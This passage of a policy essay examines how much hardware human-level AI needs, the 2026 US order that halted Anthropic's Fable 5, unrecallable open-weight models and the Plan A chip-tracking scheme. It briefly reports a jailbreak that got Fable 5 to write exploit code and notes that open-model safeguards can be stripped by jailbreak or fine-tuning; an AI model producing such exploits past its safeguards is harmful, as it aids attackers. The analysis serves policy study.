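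Byrnes has a decent argument about the synapses, since he traced the higher count to an unexplained number in a talk. His argument about the FLOP per signal is weaker. It relies partly on a paper that reduces the work of a brain cell to a few logical ANDs and ORs, and he himself suspects that the cells do other things too. Carlsmith found no consensus on the question among neuroscientists. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. Carlsmith's numbers also assume that the computer has all the memory it can use.

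On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for AI on a par with humans, measured five years after its first demonstration. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's upper figure. The forecasters shared no formula, so the reasons are harder to trace. Byrnes suspects that many of them assumed no big improvements in algorithms. The Metaculus test is also easier to pass than his own, and an enormous language model might pass it by brute force. Only one forecaster, Anthony Aguirre, gave a specific argument for such high numbers. Aguirre expected evolution to have brought the brain close to the Landauer limit, which would mean it does a huge amount of computing with the energy it uses. Byrnes answers that nerve fibres use energy just to move signals from one place to another, which isn't computing.

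Tim Dettmers, whom Byrnes had answered earlier in *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, arrived at 10^21 FLOP/s and considered even that too low. Dividing each estimate by the speed of an RTX 4090 gives the number of cards it implies, ignoring memory:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | about an eighth of one |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | 1.2 |
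| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 12 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 12 million |

The difference between 12 cards and 1,200 is important to a government. An enthusiast could buy 12 for about the price of a car and keep them in a garage. Officials would have a fair chance of noticing 1,200, which would need a building, a large power supply and someone to run them.

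### What present models need

A present-day model needs enough memory to hold all of its weights. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, and users can compress that to half a byte with some loss of quality. At half a byte each, a trillion weights take up 500 GB, which would fill the memory of 21 RTX 4090s. The model also needs working memory for the conversation so far.

The best open-weight models are larger than that. In early December 2026 the leader was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that the model has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 TB at two bytes each or 1.4 TB at half a byte each. Even the compressed version would fill the memory of 59 RTX 4090s. The model uses only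 about 104 billion of its weights for each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word), but it needs a different selection each time, so it has to keep all of them available.

A determined hobbyist can get round this by accepting a very slow model. Playtech's *Un pasionat de tehnologie a reușit să ruleze un monstru AI* describes someone who compressed the previous version, Kimi K3, to 865 GB and ran it on a home-built computer with two older gaming cards, keeping most of the model in cheaper, slower memory. The machine wrote about three tokens a second. Some models now average 20,000 tokens per answer because they reason at length first, so one answer would take nearly two hours at that speed. That is too slow for running a business but might be enough for someone who has a few hard questions and can wait.

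Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the test. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier, while the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. The gap may also be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models, now that their developers find it harder to rent American chips and to learn from American models' answers.

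A single gaming card can run only a much smaller model. Epoch AI calculated that an RTX 4090 can hold about 27 billion weights, plus a modest amount of working memory. By the same calculation, the newer RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, can hold about 40 billion. In data up to August 2025, the best models of that size were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI warned that the gap may be longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

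The strongest such model of 2026 for which there are good figures is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August. It takes up about 17 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, so it fits on the card that Byrnes chose. Willison (2026) noted with astonishment in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that its score on this index, which combines many tests, was one point behind those of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. The best open-weight model of any size scored 57 at the time, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*. In a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman had predicted that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, one of the two larger models, by late 2027, and he called that conservative. Qwen 3.8 27B came within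 one point of GLM-5.2 on this index in August 2026.

Artificial Analysis has since added harder tests to its index, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* page now gives the small model a score of 20. In late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65. If all three scores come from the same version of the index, the model on the gaming card is much further from the frontier than it appeared in August. One of the added tests measures how often a model makes things up, which may put a small model at a disadvantage because it can store fewer facts.

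Even frontier models don't yet meet every standard for general AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) includes a November test in which six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's office. None performed as well as Epoch expects of an employee, so a gaming card cannot yet run general AI by that standard. But a model with 27 billion weights nearly matched models 28 and 63 times its size on a broad set of tests, which supports Byrnes's view that good algorithms can replace a lot of hardware.

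### One copy, thousands of copies and training

Byrnes's estimate is for running one copy of an AI. If he is right that one copy needs only one graphics card, the card's owner gains something like one brilliant colleague who never sleeps. This colleague could do serious harm in a laboratory or give excellent advice on hiding money, and officials would have no reason to look at the computer. But a single copy wouldn't give a criminal group the equivalent of a tax office's staff or an army.

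A group that wanted to rival an institution would need thousands of copies of the model. Data centre owners have more chips and can also use each one more efficiently. To produce each token, a card has to read all of the weights the model uses. An RTX 4090 could read the 17 GB of weights in Qwen 3.8 27B about 59 times a second, so it could produce at most about 59 tokens a second for one user with the ordinary method of generating one token at a time. This would use only about 4% of the card's capacity for arithmetic. A data centre can use the spare capacity by running many copies of the model each time a card reads the weights. Thousands of copies therefore cost much less per copy in one building than in thousands of homes, but a government can find the building much more easily.

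Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues estimate in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with chips suited to AI, and that using them would add 30% to 40% to the country's capacity for running models. In a study they cite, small models correctly answered 88.7% of ordinary one-off questions, though the hardest needed a large model. No single group controls all those machines, so their owners could more easily overload the state with millions of separate appeals and tax schemes than support one powerful rival to it.

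Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, at least with present methods. Byrnes compares training to bringing up an engineer, whose 20 years of childhood and education use about 20 times as much of the brain's computing as one year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If one card can run the AI, 20 cards could train it in a year at the human ratio. At a ratio of 300 million, training would take about 2,300 years on all the RTX 4090s sold by early 2023. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference and guesses that future AI will be closer to the human ratio.

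A government might therefore be unable to stop people from running AI but still able to control who trains it, if it can track the chips and nobody can train well on scattered ones. Byrnes doubts that this would help much. He expects any trained model's weights to reach the dark web eventually, unless its developer publishes them first. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further to change its behavior, at a small fraction of the original cost. A government that controls training could still determine who can keep up with newer models.

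### Whether the strongest AI decides the outcome

The main objection to this argument is that how much hardware human-level AI needs matters less than who has the most hardware. If a gaming computer can run one AI as capable as John von Neumann, a large data centre should be able to run a much more capable one, or a great many like it. States and big companies would then keep their lead even if human-level AI needed very little hardware.

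Byrnes replies that some harms depend on what an AI can do in absolute terms. He thinks that one or a few AIs at von Neumann's level could probably get a deadly new virus made and released, and that a better model in a government data centre would not by itself protect anyone from it. He also doubts that powerful actors will use their advantage. Clever people and powerful institutions already exist, he says, but they have not managed to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and most of them aren't even trying to.

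An AI can also help defenders without being the strongest, if it is capable enough. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, argues that if the world's strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could by then have fitted our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. But somebody would still have to install the equipment, and Buterin notes that many government services still run on pen and paper. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also points out that an AI under its owners' control has to obey the law, so a company might not be allowed to use it against a dangerous one. This is less of a problem for governments, which can authorize their own agencies to act, within constitutional limits.

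Byrnes's reply is strongest for protection against rare disasters and weakest for taxation and most policing. Hiding money is a contest, and a tax office with a better model and a thousand copies of it should usually beat one taxpayer with a gaming computer. The overloaded courts in Hammond's scenario fall in between. People can flood a court with competent claims once their models write well enough, even if the judge has a better one. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), the research firm RedMonk argues that reaching a "good enough" level matters more than raw ability, and thinks open-weight models reached it between April and July 2026. The court's better model would help only if the law let it decide cases, or at least sort them.

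Another problem with the objection is that the lead mostly provides time, not permanent protection. If Epoch AI's gap holds, a task that only the best closed models can do today will be possible on a gaming card in about a year. Some people find it reassuring that the first human-level AI will probably be so inefficient that only the largest data centres can run it, which would give its owners a chance to prepare. Byrnes is less sure, because people try far more ideas on small machines than on huge ones, and a university group or a start-up might find the right algorithm first. Even with the full year, a government would have to move much faster than New York, which took about seven years to regain control of two ride-hailing companies.

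## A closed model stopped by order, and open models that cannot be recalled

In June 2026 the American government got one of the world's most capable AI models switched off everywhere in a single evening, which it could do because the model was closed. Less than five months later, a Chinese company released a model that scores higher on one broad index. No government can switch that model off, because the company published its weights.

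### The order of June 2026

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and passed risky requests about hacking to an older model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find software weaknesses before attackers did.

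At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before letting any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, use either model, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

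The government used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order allowing developers to volunteer their most advanced models for security vetting before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

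Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, and the two sides later gave different ones. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, or way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. Sacks also said the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

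Anthropic said the jailbreak was minor. The researchers had got Fable 5 to point out some software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, most of them older or weaker, and all eight could write that code. One was Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing, which a letter from Lutnick could not have stopped. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep this ability from anyone who wanted it. Some commentators suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic because of its existing quarrel with the Pentagon.

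On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

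Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help write standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In its own, more specific list, Anthropic promised officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but after a short ban, the government had firmer promises about future models.

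It also asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### Legal doubts and practical control

The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. A more basic problem is that the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who uses Fable 5 gets answers but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

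Rozenshtein finds the order at least plausible, though untested. The model's weights fit the definition of technology best, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would have affected only the company's foreign employees. The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, because they help people build tools for cyberattacks. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted existing law went that far.

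Facing criminal penalties, Anthropic obeyed the order within hours but called it a misunderstanding. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A government can therefore get a model switched off on weak legal grounds, at least for a few weeks.

The practical grounds were much stronger. One company held the weights, and its managers and offices were within reach of American law. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to avoid a long fight. The model ran in data centres that the government could identify, and the other companies that offered it, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were also American.

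R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a stock of chips with serial numbers. Anthropic's servers provided a chokepoint for the whole model but not for foreign users alone, because neither officials nor Anthropic could tell who was using it. Officials had tried to stop foreigners and ended up stopping Americans as well.

This is evidence against the idea that a few AI companies have already become too important to command. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, and it still switched off its best product the same evening. But this was a mild test, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order would be much harder to give against a model that ran hospitals and tax offices. Rozenshtein writes that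 even in June the government wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

### What the order did to other governments

Lutnick made no exception for allies. The definition of a foreign person he used includes any organisation not incorporated in the United States, so a British ministry needed a licence on the same terms as a Chinese company. The letter didn't exempt even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

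The return of access favoured Americans too. From 26 June some organisations in the United States could again use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in their systems. When the government lifted the controls four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. It had not yet shared even an earlier version of Mythos with the handful of Indian organisations it had been talking to, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

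So the same letter increased one state's control and reduced what others could do. A government that runs its offices on a foreign company's model depends on both that company and the company's government, which may cut it off without warning. The harm in June was small because the ban was short and the models were new. A similar ban would do more harm as more public services came to rely on such models.

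Few countries can train a model like Fable 5 themselves. Just Security also published an argument that many governments and public institutions cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed models and will build on open ones. A ministry that has downloaded an open model's weights and has its own chips can keep using the model without anyone's permission. In response to two weeks of events in the summer of 2026, Lawfare published a related warning that the United States would not stay ahead by denying its best models to others.

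Open models create a different dependence, because most of the best ones are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that Chinese developers must follow Beijing's laws and content rules, that their models are much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. A government that adopts one of these models can keep it permanently, but depends on a Chinese company, and on Beijing's consent, for the next version.

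### Why nobody can recall published weights

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Deleting the file there would not affect copies people had already downloaded. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), users can also get round an open model's built-in safeguards with a jailbreak or by fine-tuning.

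Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier that runs on the company's servers, between the user and the model, so every user got it at once. This repair would not have worked on an open model, because someone who runs one at home can leave the classifier out. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days to investigate attacks, but Moonshot can't see what people do with their own copies of its model.

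An open-weight developer therefore has to act before it releases a model. Moonshot removed data about hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. The drop was modest, and the model still did better than its predecessor. A group with suitable data could probably restore some of the missing skill through further training.

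A state still has some control over how people use published weights. Few people own the hardware to run the largest open models at a useful speed, so most rent access from a hosting company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, about twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. Amazon and Microsoft host Chinese models too. An American ban on hosting could reach all these companies, as Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic.

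*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, doubts that such a ban would be very effective. The essay is probably right about criminals, who could use a foreign host or buy their own chips.

The ban would have more effect on law-abiding businesses, which must honor contracts and satisfy auditors, so it would mostly stop the uses that worry governments least.

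A government can also stop its own companies from publishing new weights. According to the essay, this should work well if China does it, since most open-weight models come from there. In the United States, the Constitution may limit the government's power to do this. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. If they do, the government has little power to require a license before they are published.

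The remaining option is to restrict hardware. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Ryan Fedasiuk, an American researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to data centres anywhere that might serve Chinese companies. Fedasiuk called the rule overdue but said that everything would depend on enforcement. The rule could slow the training of later models, but people who already have Kimi K3.1 Pro and enough chips can keep using it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

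### Open models in December 2026

The July essay expected open-weight models to become as capable as Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. On one measure, it took about four. Raschka compared models on an index designed to track progress over time, on which the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. No closed model on the market had reached that score before Fable 5.1, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has overtaken its predecessor, Fable 5, which the government stopped in June. It did so 148 days after Fable 5's release. Closed models have since improved, and Fable 5.2 scores 368.

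The gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These numbers show no steady trend, and they leave out models that companies had built but not yet released.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over Fable 5 is less certain outside that index. Open models take longer to catch up on private tests than on public ones, and IT之家 reports that a ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions put Kimi K3.1 Pro 13th among all models. In the results that IT之家 reproduces, it beats Fable 5.1 on command-line tasks, 65.7 to 57.9, but loses on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 51.1 to 57.6 when neither model can use tools. It also loses on ExploitBench, a hacking test, 74.7 to 83.0, so the open model may not have caught up in hacking, the ability that worried the government in June.

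Amazon, whose researchers had reported the jailbreak of Fable 5, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Ergo is the best American open-weight model and scores 323 on Raschka's index, a level that Fable 5 was the first to reach. Ergo may be much weaker at hacking, which would explain some of the difference in treatment. Still, less than six months after the government forced a company to withdraw a model that the company could repair within weeks, Amazon released a model of similar general ability that nobody can repair or withdraw.

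### American and Chinese policy on release

American policy has mostly not restricted published weights. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded weights anyone could download. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. The voluntary review of new models, set up in June 2026, reportedly also exempts American open-weight models (Hess 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

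One argument for leaving open models alone is that if the United States discouraged its own, people elsewhere would probably use Chinese ones, over which Washington would have less influence. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that open models carry foreseeable risks and should face the same review as closed ones. Review before publication matters more for open models because nobody can change every copy afterward.

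AI companies want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk tests.

China moved towards licensing on 16 October, when its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of powerful models. The controls would cover a model if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if it had at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). No Chinese model was known to have reached the compute threshold by then, but four had passed the threshold for weights.

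The ministry justified the controls much as Hammond might have, saying that "non-state actors" might use such technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, as Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports. But it also said the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and that exporters could proceed with exports connected with open-source development once they had registered them. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes this as automatic licensing.

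The proposal would therefore let China stop open releases, though it has not yet done so. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, less than three weeks after the proposal. ChinaTalk had predicted that companies might hurry to publish large models before the rules became final. If Beijing later refused licences, it would limit open models more than Washington could, and governments that had chosen Chinese models to avoid depending on America would lose their supply of new ones.

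### The dispute over training on rivals' outputs

The United States says that Chinese companies owe part of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, in this case an American model. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "open source is not open season on American IP".

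Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats Bessent's complaint as a trade argument and finds it more plausible than the claim that open weights will destroy investment in better models.

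If Chinese developers depend on distillation, American companies can hold open models back by preventing others from training on their models' answers. A US official told Reuters that the government considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Anthropic has started to test this. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that in October the company stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, a trick that had helped people extract the model's reasoning. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon afterwards to show much about the effect. A longer lag in 2027 would support the official's view, although the new chip rule could also cause one. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not blacklisted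 the Chinese companies over distillation. It was relying on technical defences like Anthropic's, limits on public purchasing and support for American open models.

### Whether rising costs will end open releases

Open releases could also stop because nobody wants to pay for them. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of training a recent open-weight model at more than $100 million and asks whether a company would give one away if it cost $10 billion in 2030. Some developers already keep their best models closed. On 16 November, Alibaba, which published the small Qwen model that fits on a gaming card, released its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, only as a service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

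But a company can earn money from a model it gives away. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service. Its licence also requires a separate agreement from any company that hosts the model for others and takes in more than $20 million a year, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Amazon sells the computing power people need to run Ergo, so it may gain from a free model even if nobody pays for the weights. The Manhattan Institute adds that state subsidies support Chinese open models, and a government that wants influence abroad may keep paying after investors lose interest.

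Followers can also spend less than leaders. ChinaTalk puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP as of October, a fifth of the threshold in the Chinese proposal, yet Chinese open models were only a few months behind the frontier on Raschka's index. Rising costs therefore seem more likely to reduce how many companies publish leading models, and perhaps to lengthen the lag, than to end open releases. But with so few companies left, a change of policy in Beijing or at Amazon could quickly end most of these releases.

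Even then, people would keep the models they had. These would become less useful for hiding money as tax offices got newer AI, but no less useful for causing the kind of harm that worries Byrnes, such as the release of a new virus.

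## Plan A and whether governments could track the chips

Governments cannot recall a published model, but they can try to control the chips needed to train the next one. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed doing this worldwide. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would jointly register and inspect nearly every AI chip. If that worked, people outside governments' reach could keep running old models but would find it very hard to train competitive new ones.

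### Why chips are easier to control than models

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. People can copy data and algorithms as easily as model weights, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make computing power the most practical of the three to regulate.

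Governments can detect large-scale use of computing power, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. They can withhold computing power by stopping a buyer from getting chips, and they can measure it in chips or in FLOP. Only a handful of companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, have factories that can produce them. Those factories depend on a small number of suppliers for the machines that print the finest circuits.

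Counting also has a legal advantage. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will take before it starts, and an auditor can verify the figure afterwards. So if a law requires safety tests for any run above, say, 10^26 FLOP, a developer can tell before training whether the requirement will apply, even though nobody can yet measure how good the model will be at hacking.

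Sastry and colleagues don't expect such rules to catch everything, because some specialised models need little computing and could still be dangerous, for example in military use. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing, partly to protect privacy.

### What the plan would require

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a year-by-year story. The project recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it. In the story, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have taken over AI research completely. They then hold back superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040.

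Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the plan's text, sets out the chip rules in two essays. Chip factories and their customers would register with the government and admit inspectors, and customers would need further permission to resell a chip. Data centres would register, protect themselves against cyberattack, publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the code they claimed.

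The two governments would also have to find the chips that people already own. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes this as only slightly harder than controlling new chips. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and officials could trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. Owners would then move their chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", and each country's auditors could inspect the other country's sites.

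Inspection equipment that could do the job does not exist yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to prepare. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the engineering firm's pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The system records network traffic and repeats some of the computing to check what the chips did. The price looks manageable. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, put the initial hardware at a few billion dollars and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at 0.1% to 1%.

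Inspectors can report cheating but can't stop it, so the plan also includes a way to halt chips remotely. Chips would work only while they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need messages from China. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could withhold the messages. The plan needs remote halting because the stock of chips would grow while the deal restricted how developers used them. If the deal collapsed and the chips couldn't be disabled, both countries would have far more computing power than they had at the start and strong reasons to race.

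From 2030 the two countries would also stop companies from training new open-weight models, though nobody would search computers for old ones. In exchange, companies would have to publish their research so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. The AI Futures Project predicts that, as a result, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less confident, because a government could adopt the ban and skip the requirement to publish.

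In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the project estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade before 2040.

### The chips that inspectors would miss

Missing even 1.5% of the world's chips could matter, because 1.5% of 20 million is 300,000. The 20 million figure is illustrative, but probably not far off. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them. If half of that buys chips at $40,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, the four companies will add about 8 million chips that year.

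Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* offers another check. It estimates that an American national project could assemble the equivalent of 27 million H100s, counting some that companies had yet to buy. A world total equivalent to 20 to 40 million H100s is therefore a reasonable guess for late 2026. The number that inspectors miss depends on this total, but even more on the share they find:

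| Share tracked | Untracked, of 20 million | Untracked, of 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 98.5% | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 95% | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Epoch AI calculates that 27 million H100s could do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At the same rate, 300,000 could do about 3 × 10^27. That is 30 times the threshold in China's proposed export controls and about 150 times the largest Chinese training runs as of October 2026. Real training runs are slower, because the chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data. But even at a third of that rate, someone who controlled all 300,000 could do 50 times as much computing in 100 days as the largest Chinese training runs used.

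The AI Futures Project has a much higher threshold for danger in mind when it says that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Its concern is an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owner gains a decisive military advantage over a rival with the other 98.5%. The secret project would also have to run experiments, avoid detection and do without help from the best legal models, whose use inspectors would monitor. The AI Futures Project member who gave the deal even odds assumed that the cheats would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal, and put the chance that their AI would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%.

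The missing chips pose a different problem for a state worried about its own citizens, because they would probably belong to many owners. At $40,000 each, 300,000 chips cost $12 billion, so hardly anyone except a government or a very large company could buy them all. About 20 H100s have enough memory to run a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so 300,000 could run it in 15,000 places at once. Plan A accepts that because people already have the weights, but it would limit how good the models in those places could become.

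### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

The best evidence on how well governments can track chips comes from American efforts to keep them out of China. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced chips to China since 2022. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) argues that smuggling has seriously undermined those restrictions. Chinese buyers have strong reasons to want the American chips, which are faster, more plentiful and easier to program than the ones they can buy legally. Past smugglers of American technology also seldom faced penalties.

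Nobody knows exactly how many chips get through. CNAS estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, and the width of that range shows how little officials can see. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) uses trade and company records to trace how the chips travel. Some go to universities and some pass through Southeast Asia. Kondi also maps the owners of one company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. That sum would buy 115,000 H100s at $40,000 each.

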